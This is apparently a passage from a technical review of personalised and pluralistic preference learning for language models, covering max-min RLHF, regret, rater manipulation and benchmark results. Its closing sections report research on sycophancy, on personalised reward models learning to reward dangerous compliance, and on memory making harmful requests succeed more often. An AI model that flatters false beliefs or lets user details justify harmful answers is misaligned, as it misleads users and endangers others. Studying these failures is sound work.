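To find the worst-off group, the program has to compare one group's rewards with another's. In the college example, information about the Pell Grant is worth 10 to low-income students and 0 to high-income students, while the other content is worth 0 and 1. Suppose the policy shows the grant information with probability p. Leaving out the KL penalty, the average reward is 10p for low-income students and 1 − p for high-income students. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal:

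10p = 1 − p, so p = 1/11

The policy therefore shows the grant information only 9% of the time. Low-income students care about it so much that even this small chance of seeing it gives them the same average reward as the others, and the more they care, the less often the policy shows it.

The developer might instead rescale each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1. The equation then becomes p = 1 − p, and the policy shows the grant information half the time. Or the developer might keep the original rewards but add 1 to both of the high-income group's, giving 10p = 2 − p, so p = 2/11. (With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that shows the two equally often, the KL penalty leaves all three answers unchanged.)

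Adding 1 does not change anybody's preferences or the choices that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Yet a developer can produce any answer by adding the right constant to one group's rewards. For example, the best policy always shows the grant information if the developer adds 10 to the high-income group's original rewards, but never shows it if the developer instead adds 1 to the low-income group's.

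The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gaps between rewards from how consistently people choose, but someone can choose consistently without caring much. To compare these gaps between groups, a developer has to assume that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences.

A lemma by Mukherjee and colleagues also depends on these constants. According to the lemma, the worst-off group is the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can change whether that group is worst off without changing its best policy, so the lemma can hold only under some convention that sets the zero point of each group's rewards.

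### Where to put zero

One convention sets each group's zero at the reward it gets from the reference policy, so the program maximises the smallest gain. This is appealing because no group should end up worse off than before, but in the college example, any change from the reference policy helps one group and hurts the other. The smallest-gain rule therefore keeps the reference policy, and if that policy shows the grant information 10% of the time, the rate stays at 10%.

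A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it actually gets, and the program minimises the largest regret. Low-income students could get at most 10, so their regret is 10 − 10p. High-income students could get at most 1, so theirs is p. The largest regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 10/11. This rule does give weight to strong preferences, and adding a constant to a group's rewards no longer changes the result because the constant cancels out.

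Some methods go further and change the units as well as the zero. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work that subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Variational preference learning replaces each reward with an average win probability, as described earlier. Both give an even split here:

| What the program compares | How often the policy shows grant information |
|---|---|
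| Original rewards, with each group's worst response at zero | 1/11 |
| Original rewards, with 1 added for high-income students | 2/11 |
| Rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Win probabilities against the two responses | 1/2 |
| Gain over the reference policy | As often as the reference policy does |
| Regret | 10/11 |

Minimising the largest regret gives the policy closest to the one with the highest average utility, which always shows the grant information. This method still requires utility gaps of the same size to mean the same thing in both groups. If low-income students valued the information at 100, the probability of showing it would rise to 100/101, so a group can gain by exaggerating how much it values an answer. Using win probabilities instead limits that gain, but also hides real differences in need.

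Regret can also depend on responses that the policy never gives. Suppose there were a third response worth 11 to low-income students and −10 to high-income students. Low-income students' regret would go up because their best available response would now be worth 11. The best policy would then show the grant information all the time instead of 10/11 of the time, and would still never give the third response.

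### Combining separately trained policies

EM-DPO, the grouping method described earlier, produces one policy for each group of users, so the developer has no policy for a user whose group is unknown. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore combine the group policies into one by minimising the largest regret.

MPO, short for mixing preference optimization, also starts from a policy for each group. It normalises a group's reward by subtracting a constant for each prompt:

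normalised r_u(x, y) = r_u(x, y) − β log E[e^(r_u(x, y′)/β)]

The average is over responses y′ from the reference policy. By the formula for the best policy, the right side equals β log(π_u(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π_u is group u's own best policy. Substituting this into the max-min objective leaves −β · KL(π ‖ π_u) for each group. The max-min policy therefore minimises the largest KL divergence from any group's best policy. As shown earlier, a group's regret under the RLHF objective, which includes the KL penalty, is β times this divergence, so MPO minimises the largest regret.

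Wang and colleagues show that the solution is a weighted product of the group policies, like the product of base-function policies described earlier, except that the weights are calculated without a user's answers. The program samples prompts, generates several responses to each from the reference policy, and calculates how likely each group policy is to give those responses. It then updates the weights by multiplying each one by a factor and rescaling them all. No language model needs further training. In the college example with β at 0.1, the best weight on the low-income group's policy is 0.11, but that policy favours the grant information so strongly that the combined policy shows it 91% of the time.

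A product of policies tends to produce compromises, while a weighted average, which picks one of the policies at random for each response, preserves the groups' favourites. Suppose one group's policy gives long, medium and short answers 80%, 19% and 1% of the time, and the other group's gives them 1%, 19% and 80% of the time. An equally weighted average gives the medium answer 19% of the time. An equally weighted product gives it 52% of the time, because that answer is reasonably likely under both policies.

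In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues treated helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the three "groups" and used Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the reference model. The table shows the lowest of the three win rates:

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Max-min RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Reward Soups, which averages the models with equal weights | 44.8% | 50.0% |

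At β = 0.1, all three methods lost to the untrained reference model on at least one objective. At β = 0.5, MPO beat the reference model on all three objectives. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of how each method combines groups, because max-min RLHF used ready-made reward models from the internet while MPO's policies learned directly from preference comparisons. In addition, the "groups" were qualities of an answer that one user may want at the same time, not people with conflicting preferences.

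MPO requires less training, but the developer has to keep every group's policy in memory. To add a group, the developer has to train another policy and find new weights.

### Weighting groups by their losses

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the max-min idea to DPO:

minimise over π: the highest DPO loss of any group

The abbreviation GRPO also stands for an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. The DPO loss is low when the policy's implied rewards predict the group's choices well. It depends only on differences between rewards, so it avoids the problem of choosing a zero point for them.

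The training loop in max-min RLHF switches completely to the group that is currently worst off. This method instead gives every group a weight and changes the weights gradually. After each comparison from group g, the program multiplies that group's weight by

e^(step size × loss × N / N_g)

where N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from group g. The factor N / N_g makes up for how seldom the program samples a small group. The program then rescales the weights and updates the policy, with larger steps for groups with larger weights. Suppose two groups supply equal amounts of data, start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5. If each round multiplies their weights by e^0.9 and e^0.5, the first group's share is 60% after one round and 98% after ten. In practice its loss should fall as the policy improves, which slows the shift.

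Most of the weight can go to a group that training cannot help. If the members of a group choose at random, the group's loss cannot fall below 0.69 on average. Another group's loss might be 0.6 and could fall to 0.3 with more training, but the first group would still get most of the weight.

In the main version of Ramesh and colleagues' method, the prompt also names the group, so the policy can give different answers to different groups. A flexible enough model therefore does not have to choose between groups, and the researchers note that its ideal policy is the same with or without the max-min objective. The method mainly helps when a model has learned some groups' preferences less well than others'.

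The method was tested on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters. For each question, the model learned to prefer the country's most popular answer to another option chosen at random. A version of the method with a squared loss improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. The two worst-served countries, apparently Egypt and Japan, had more data than some of the others, but the original model was already less accurate on them. Weighting countries only by the amount of data would not have accounted for this. The test could not measure disagreement within countries, because it treated each country's most popular answer as everyone's.

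Users' preferences may also differ from those in the training data, for instance when the users live in a different region from the raters. To guard against this, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train for the worst case among preference distributions close to the one in the data. Their method does not rely on named groups.

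### Should the worst-off group decide?

The most obvious objection to max-min RLHF is that a tiny group can have a large effect. If 1% of users want the short necklace answer, an even split means the other 99% get the answer they want only half the time. A defender can reply that standard RLHF gives a minority's interests little weight, and that an egalitarian rule is meant to ignore group size. This reply is stronger when the minority has a serious need than when it has a different taste. It also assumes that the group is genuine. A few raters who coordinated their answers could form a group and change the policy for everybody.

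A group whose rewards are always low causes a different problem. Suppose one group values every response at −5, and the others always get more than that. No policy can improve the lowest reward, so only the KL penalty matters, and the best policy is the reference policy. The other groups therefore gain nothing from training, even though this group doesn't care which response it gets. Measuring regret instead of reward fixes this case, because an indifferent group's regret is zero under every policy, apart from the KL penalty.

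Another objection is that users do worse on average. In the college example, max-min training on the original rewards gives an average utility of 0.91, close to the 0.8 of standard RLHF and far below the maximum of 2. Minimising the largest regret gives 1.89, so much of the loss in this example comes from the choice of zero. But some loss is unavoidable whenever preventing a small loss for the worst off means giving up a large gain for most people. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the max-min objective may be too conservative and suggest a mixture of worst-case and average performance. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each.

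The outcome also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of people want the long necklace answer and 40% want the short one. If the groups are countries, always giving the long answer yields an average reward of 0.6 in both, while giving each answer half the time yields 0.5. The max-min policy therefore always gives the long answer, as a majority vote would, and 40% of people in each country never get what they want. If the groups are instead people who like long answers and people who like short ones, the max-min policy gives each answer half the time.

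Splitting a group into two with identical rewards does not change the max-min policy, so nobody gains by dividing a group artificially, as they could under a rule that averages the groups' rewards with equal weights. But dividing users into very small groups leaves each reward model with fewer comparisons to learn from, which makes its estimates noisier. The lowest of many noisy estimates may belong to a group that is not badly served, and the policy would then change to correct a measurement error.

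Comparison data cannot determine which groups should count or how to scale their rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* calls the choice of how to combine preferences "inherently a social and policy question". Standard RLHF also makes this choice, but implicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits max-min RLHF and similar methods with making the rule more explicit, so that people who would lose under it can at least see it and object.

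## How well do these methods predict real people?

A personalised reward model is useful only if it predicts a user's choices better than a shared model does. With simulated users, the best methods have beaten a shared model by more than 30 percentage points. With real raters, the gain has often been about one point, and several methods have done worse than the shared model.

### Simulated users and real raters

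Some datasets, such as UltraFeedback-P, define each user by a scoring rule. PersonalLLM, another such dataset, uses eight existing reward models as its users. These datasets can show whether an algorithm recovers preferences that the researchers already know. But a scoring rule is always consistent, and the researchers decide how much the users disagree.

Other researchers use a language model to simulate users, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with GPT-4. These tests are harder because the reward model has to learn how a description such as "likes simple answers" applies to real texts. But they still measure how well the reward model predicts simulated choices, rather than those of real people.

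Measuring how much people would gain from these methods requires data from real raters, with a record of who gave each answer. Nobody knows the raters' true preferences, though, so when a prediction doesn't match a rater's answer, the error may be the model's or the rater's.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested the same methods on all three kinds of user. Besides PersonalLLM, they used P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built from opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style, and the five people who had given the most answers in Reddit TLDR, a dataset of summaries. The lower rows show each method's gain or loss in points compared with a single shared model, at the largest training size:

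| | PersonalLLM | P-SOUPS | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8 reward models | 6 simulated personas | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 87% | 100% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users dissent | 16% | 98% | 27% |
| Accuracy of the shared model | 74% | 49% | 64% |
| A separate model for each user | +12 | +31 | −2 |
| P-RLHF (user embeddings) | +14 | +37 | +4 |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | +7 | +2 | −5 |
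| VPL | 0 | +13 | 0 |

GPO trains a small network to predict a user's choices from the embeddings of her earlier choices. For P-RLHF, Dong and colleagues trained a reward model that takes a user embedding as input.

The gain of 37 points comes largely from the design of P-SOUPS. Its users disagree about every pair, so a shared model can do little better than chance. The gain of 4 points on Reddit TLDR is more informative about real people, but P-RLHF needed a lot of data to achieve it. With 1,000 training comparisons, P-RLHF was 2 points behind the shared model.

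Averages can also hide a large gain for an unusual user. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, P-RLHF with 57% and a separate model with 71%. VPL had the same accuracy as the shared model for all eight users, including this one, which is the pattern posterior collapse would produce.

### Three datasets of real raters

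PRISM, Reddit TLDR and Community Alignment all record which person gave each answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment and compared it with earlier datasets.

| | PRISM | Reddit TLDR | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,500 people, including balanced samples from the US and Britain | A small group of raters, 40 of whom gave at least 50 answers | 3,603 paid raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
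| Comparisons per person | Median of 19, from 6 conversations | About 3,750 for each of those 40 | Median of 67, from 26 conversations |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | Several for some pairs | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM participants started their own conversations, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Since only one person judged each prompt, the dataset can't show how often two people would disagree about the same responses. Cai and colleagues used only the 1,287 participants with at least six conversations in their tests of Meta Reward Modeling.

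We can estimate how often Reddit TLDR raters disagree from the figures for the five busiest. If all five judged each pair of summaries, exactly one rater dissented on 22% of pairs (49% minus 27%) and two dissented on 27%, so two raters picked at random would disagree 25% of the time. This is close to the 28% in the original summarisation study.

Community Alignment has fewer answers per person than Reddit TLDR but covers far more people and topics. Raters chose the best of four responses and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Some prompts have ten or more raters, so researchers can measure disagreement on them directly, which is useful for both distributional and personalised methods.

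Before collecting these data, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. They scored each person's choices on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from security to self-expression. In every country, the scores had a single peak near the middle, with many people on each side. This looks more like a continuum than the opposed camps in many simulations. But each score averages only about seven choices, so some of the spread is due to chance.

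### Comparisons on the same raters

Cai and colleagues ran several personalised methods on PRISM and Reddit TLDR. They used half of the people to train each method and treated the other half as new users, who supplied some answers for the method to adapt to. On Reddit TLDR, each training user supplied 100 comparisons and each new user 50. The table gives the difference from a single shared reward model, in points, averaged over 20 random divisions of the users:

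| Method | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users | TLDR, training users | TLDR, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the shared model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| VPL | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| GPO | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| PAL | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| LoRe | −1.3 | −1.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, with a trained reward model | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

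The last row uses the same older embeddings as the shared model. With newer embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling's lead on Reddit TLDR was 1.8 points, but the shared model might have improved with those too.

Training a shared model on relevant data improved predictions much more than personalising it did. An off-the-shelf reward model scored 59.5% on PRISM and 62.6% on Reddit TLDR. A shared model trained on other people's comparisons from the same dataset scored about 5 points higher, and the best personalised method added about 1 point more.

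GPO's results show that simulated users can be misleading. Dong and colleagues found that on PersonalLLM, which uses simulated users, GPO predicted new users' choices with 83% accuracy after 30 answers from each, 9 points better than a shared model. On PRISM, which uses real people, GPO showed no gain for new users.

### The worst-served users

Cai and colleagues also measured accuracy for the users each method served worst. They report that Meta Reward Modeling was more accurate than the other methods for the worst-served tenth, fifth and half of users. On PRISM, its accuracy for new users was 37.9% in the worst-served tenth, 43.9% in the worst-served fifth and 53.2% in the worst-served half, compared with 64.9% overall.

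Bad luck could explain all three figures. Suppose the model had a true accuracy of 65% for every user, and each user had ten independent test pairs, about half the median number of comparisons in PRISM. The worst tenth of users would average 37%, the worst fifth 44% and the worst half 53%. The actual figures are almost the same.

The method's trained starting point also doesn't seem to help the worst-served users in particular. Adding it raised accuracy by 1.8 points both for the worst tenth of new users and overall. To find out whether some people really are harder to predict, researchers would need more test answers from each person, or a second set from the users whose first answers were predicted least accurately.

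### Benchmarks for personalisation

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench to test SynthesizeMe, and tried to remove the pairs of responses on which personalisation can't help. It contains 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants, each with at least five comparisons. A language model first selected prompts that seemed personal, and the researchers then kept the pairs that divided their judges, as described earlier. Such pairs may divide people too, but judges can also disagree because two responses are about equally good.

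Even on these pairs, the existing personalised methods GPO, VPL and PAL were less accurate than a shared reward model. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, they were 12 to 13 points behind on Chatbot Arena and 6 to 10 points behind on PRISM. The shared model had an advantage because it learned from the much larger unfiltered datasets. A fairer test is to add information about the user to that same model. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas, with or without past choices, changed its accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, depending on the model's size and the dataset, and all these changes could be due to chance.

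*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. One user with a problem at work, for example, wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points on the list and another that avoided them. A reward model is correct if it gives the first answer the higher score. No user chose between the answers, so the benchmark tests whether a model can infer a user's stated needs, not whether it can predict their choices.

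Without information about the user, the best score was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle. It scored 72.4% on arts and 75.5% on society. Giving it the user's list of wishes raised its scores by more than 20 points, to between 98% and 99%. Scores without the list were well above chance partly because many personal wishes are also widely shared. The answers also differed slightly in general quality. Human annotators rated the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6.

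Ma and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on Chatbot Arena and tested them on these questions. Averaged over the three subjects, a modified version of VPL that received the user's history beat a shared model without the history by 7 points when both used an 8-billion-parameter language model, but trailed it by 14 points when both used a 3-billion-parameter one. A reversal this large makes it hard to say which method is better in general.

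A benchmark for reward models is most useful if the models that score high on it lead to better responses. Ma and colleagues tested this with six reward models, using each one to pick the best of 16 responses and, separately, to train a policy. A language model then scored the responses against the users' lists. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.14.

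A correlation of 0.37 across only six models is weak evidence, since random orderings would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.45. The reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy was also the most useful of the six, but the one with the lowest accuracy came second in both practical tests.

### Why agreement hides the gains

As with UltraFeedback-P, agreement between users limits the gain from personalisation. Suppose users split evenly on 20% of pairs and agree on the rest. A shared model gets 50% of the divisive pairs right, and a personalised model gets 80%. If both have the same accuracy on the other pairs, the overall gain is

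0.20 × (80% − 50%) = 6 points

A gain of 30 points for people who disagree, on 20% of pairs, raises accuracy on the whole dataset by only 6 points. If the personalised model is also 2 points less accurate on the other 80%, perhaps because it overfits each user's few answers, the overall gain drops to 4.4 points.

The Reddit TLDR figures also show that a shared model could still improve substantially. If two random raters agree 75% of the time, a shared model that always picked the more popular summary would be right at least 75% of the time. The five raters agreed with their own majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, which slightly overstates what such a model could achieve because each rater's vote counts towards the majority. A perfect shared model would therefore score between 75% and about 85%, but Dong and colleagues' model scored 64%. Much of its error comes from mispredicting what most raters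 prefer, which personalisation does not directly fix.

### Why people are hard to predict

People sometimes contradict themselves. Suppose a rater picks her usual favourite with probability q. As in the earlier 60–40 example, two answers to the same question then match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If her answers match 80% of the time, q is about 89%, and no model can predict her choices more accurately than that on average. If they match 70% of the time, the limit is about 82%.

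There is little direct evidence about how consistently raters compare chatbot responses. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, but they base this on the reliability of survey answers, not on repeated comparisons. They also cite research in which people were less consistent when they had no strong opinion or when two responses were very similar. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, a 2026 study, one annotator rescored some images after six months. The two rounds agreed only moderately (weighted κ = 0.54), and the annotator seemed to have become more sensitive to errors in the images. One person's image scores are weak evidence about chatbot users in general, but they illustrate that a preference can change as well as vary at random.

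Most people also supply few answers. A typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. Researchers set half aside for testing, which left about ten from around three conversations. These may show what she thinks about three subjects but not what she wants on a fourth. When Cai and colleagues fitted each new user's weights without a trained starting point, accuracy was 63.1%, about a percentage point below the shared model's. More answers can help. Ryan and colleagues found that SynthesizeMe's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 percentage points per additional past choice as the number of choices increased from 2 to 15.

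Even many choices from users reveal little about their preferences if the responses they choose between are too similar. For example, some users who have lost a relative may want a religious message of comfort and others a secular one, but their choices will not show this difference if every response is secular. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that language models usually offer one-sided choices like this. When they drew four responses from one model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model to write four responses with diverse values, this rose to 60%.

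They then tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. Using prompts from PRISM, they tried to train language models to favour each end of their two value scales. Models trained on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 language models, beat the untrained ones only about half the time. Models trained on deliberately varied responses from a single model won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so this is not a direct test of predicting people. But it suggests that small gains on PRISM may partly reflect which responses its participants saw, not only how similar their preferences are. Community Alignment used deliberately varied responses for this reason.

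### From experiments to deployed models

These experiments do not show whether any laboratory trains its deployed models with rater-specific rewards, distributional rewards or a max-min objective. Meta's researchers published the Community Alignment dataset to support personalised and distributional methods, among others, but this is not evidence that Meta trains its own products this way.

A chatbot that adapts to its users may not have been trained this way either, because a developer can put information about the user into the prompt. Ryan and colleagues tested an imitation of ChatGPT's memory feature, in which a language model kept a running list of notes about each user. With these notes, a 70-billion-parameter judge was 0.9 points more accurate on Chatbot Arena and 0.2 points less accurate on PRISM than a judge given no information about the user. Both differences were well within the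 margin of error.

Prediction accuracy is also only an indirect measure of what users would gain. Cai and colleagues did not use their reward models to produce responses, and they acknowledge that accuracy may not reflect user satisfaction. PReF's volunteers judged final responses, but did not compare them with responses from a policy trained on a shared reward. A test in which real users made this comparison on their own questions would show more directly whether a gain of one or two points in accuracy is worth having.

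## What harms can follow from serving each user's preferences?

Even a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly could do harm, because people sometimes choose answers that are false or endanger others. Personalised models also depend on a record of what each person likes. When many people's preferences train one policy, some can gain by misreporting theirs.

### Raters who misreport

Take again the prompt on which 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If everyone answers honestly, B has the highest Borda count, so the 60% do not get their favourite. They can change this by pretending to like B least, which means choosing C whenever a comparison offers B and C:

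| Average win rate against the other two | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| All of A's supporters pretend to like B least | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Just over a third of A's supporters would be enough, because A overtakes B once more than 20% of all raters misreport in this way.

The tactic can backfire if both sides use it. Suppose 45% of raters honestly rank the responses A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, A, C, and 10% put C first. If each large group instead ranks the other's favourite last, C wins 55% of its comparisons against A and 55% against B. C then gets the highest reward, although 90% of raters like it least.

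A training method is strategy-proof if no rater can get a policy she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that max-min RLHF is not strategy-proof. In its example, one rater cares only about one feature, say brevity, and another cares equally about brevity and warmth. Response a scores ½ on both features, while response b scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters answer honestly, the policy gives response a, which is worth ½ to each of them. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, response a appears worthless to her, and a policy that must always give the same response switches to response b, which is actually worth ¾ to her. A policy that can mix responses gives response b 57% of the time, so she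 still gains.

Methods that maximise the average reward can do much worse when a rater exaggerates. Suppose ten raters each value option a at 0.1 and option b at 0, while an eleventh values a at 0 and b at 0.001. She can claim to care intensely about a feature of b that matters to nobody, such as its formatting. If the method lets her claim a reward above 1 for b, it chooses b, and the raters' total utility is 0.001 instead of 1.

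Making a method strategy-proof can greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategy-proof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average utility. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between at most two fixed outcomes. A rule that uses chance can only pick at random among rules of these kinds. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to her alone, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99. Following one rater gives an average utility of about 0.1, while the shared second choice would give 0.99.

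Their own method avoids this limit by assuming that the policy can vary each feature of its responses independently. It fits a separate set of weights for each rater, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the policy on those medians, using cautious estimates where there is little data. Suppose three raters give brevity weights of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The average is slightly positive, so a policy trained on it would favour short answers. The first rater could make the average negative by claiming a weight of −1, but the median would stay at 0.2 even if she claimed a still lower weight.

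The guarantee is only approximate, because errors in the fitted weights can leave a small gain from misreporting. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on this gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve it, provided they cover every kind of response the policy might give. The bound on the loss in average utility is roughly

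√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

up to constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term means that doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the same precision.

Adding raters does not always make the median harmless, although the first term suggests that it does. The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the mean, which happens when preferences are symmetric around the mean. In the college example, the mean favours the grant information by 1.2, but the median favours the other content by 1 however many users answer. The median rule therefore gives the same result as standard RLHF, and its protection against exaggeration again means ignoring real need.

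Other designs discourage exaggeration with payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several, including a 2024 proposal by Sun and colleagues for fine-tuning with several reward models. Many extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, in which participants pay for the loss their reports cause others. If a participant's report changes the policy in a way that leaves the others worse off by 3, she pays 3, so she has no reason to exaggerate to get a change worth only 2 to her. But paying or charging raters is often impractical, and how much someone will pay depends on how much money she has.

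An and Du review another approach, developed mainly for auctions, in which a program trains the decision rule and penalises the most anyone could gain by lying. The program has to search for profitable lies, and if it misses some, the rule can look safer than it is.

Most of these incentives to lie disappear if a user's answers affect only her own reward model, because lying would then make the responses she gets worse. But many personalised models share an encoder or base functions, so somebody with many accounts could distort those parts for everyone. A user may also lie to obtain something the developer would otherwise withhold.

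### Losing common standards

In a shared reward model, one person's wish for dangerous instructions has little influence because most other raters choose the refusal. A personalised model learns mainly from that person's choices, so if she keeps choosing the response that complies, it will learn to score compliance highly.

Personalisation can also make a reward model less safe when users ask for nothing dangerous. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it separately for each user. On the two synthetic datasets, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, the fine-tuned models predicted users' choices better, but their scores on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench fell by up to 20%. On Reddit TLDR, which uses real raters, both kinds of performance stayed about the same.

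The preferences in P-SOUPS have nothing to do with safety, so the decline in safety there was probably a side effect of training. Because Dong and colleagues compared each model with its state before fine-tuning, some of the decline might also occur if a developer fine-tuned one shared model on the same narrow data.

Information about a user can make a model less safe even when the reward model stays the same. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested chat agents that store memories of their users. In most categories of harm, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded more often against these agents than against the same models without memory, even though the memories were harmless. Safety fell most in agents that stored detailed episodes and least in one that stored more abstract memories. A plausible explanation is that a remembered fact, such as the user's job in a hospital,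 makes a dangerous request look legitimate.

One remedy is to keep a common safety reward s(x, y) outside the personalised part and add it to the user's reward:

total reward = r_u(x, y) + λ · s(x, y)

The weight λ sets how much safety counts, but a large enough difference in the user's reward can still outweigh it. If a user's reward for a dangerous answer is 5 higher than for a refusal, and the safety term is only 3 lower, the policy learns to give the dangerous answer. A constraint is stricter because it rules out every response that fails a shared safety test and uses the user's reward only to rank the rest.

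The HH-RLHF experiment described earlier supports keeping the two parts separate, because the reward model trained only on harmlessness was by far the best at rejecting harmful responses. It could not judge helpfulness, but the personalised reward could. However, the developer must know which criterion each rater used, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this information often does not exist. A constraint also needs a threshold, and comparisons do not fix the zero point of the scores for each prompt, so raters would have to say whether a response is acceptable as well as which of two is better.

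### Agreeing with false beliefs

Suppose 10% of users believe a false claim. Given one answer that endorses the claim and one that corrects it, they choose the endorsement 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 10% of the time. The endorsement wins 18% of the pooled comparisons, so a shared reward model scores it 1.5 below the correction. A model personalised to one of the believers scores it 2.2 above. Both models fit their data perfectly, but the personalised one would train a policy to confirm the user's mistake.

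Researchers call excessive agreement of this kind sycophancy. It can occur without personalisation. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o for sycophancy, although all users shared the same model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt. It also examines whether raters prefer responses that validate the user. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more validating response in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

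Much of the preference for validation appeared where the user was right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment it was −2.3. A reward model could therefore learn flattery from some datasets and not from others. These figures are averages over many raters, and a personalised model would also learn the habits of anyone who nearly always chooses validation.

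One experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes close to using a written persona as a judge, although they did not train personalised reward models. They had a language model write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and used another to score responses during reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, policies agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained to emphasise a value and 36.9% when trained to suppress it. Emphasis produced more inappropriate agreement than suppression for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis produced more for some and less for others. A persona that describes a user as wanting support could have a similar effect if the judge scores agreement as support.

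There is more evidence about chat models that receive information about the user in the prompt or from a memory system. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to draw unwarranted agreement for a particular fictional user. They varied what came before the message:

| What the model saw first | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 points |
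| Her profile, then a long conversation with her | +3.5 points |
| Her profile, then a long conversation about science and maths | +2.4 points |
| A long conversation with a user, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about science and maths | −1.5 points |

The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The messages were designed to match the profiles, so the figures show how susceptible the models are, not how often this happens to real users.

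Memory systems can make the problem worse by storing a user's belief without the correction that followed it. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems on simulated conversations in which users expressed scientific, medical or moral misconceptions. Sycophancy was up to 40% higher than when the model was given the conversation itself. The researchers mainly blame the step that extracts short snippets from what the user said, and report that simple changes to the memory system greatly reduced the effect.

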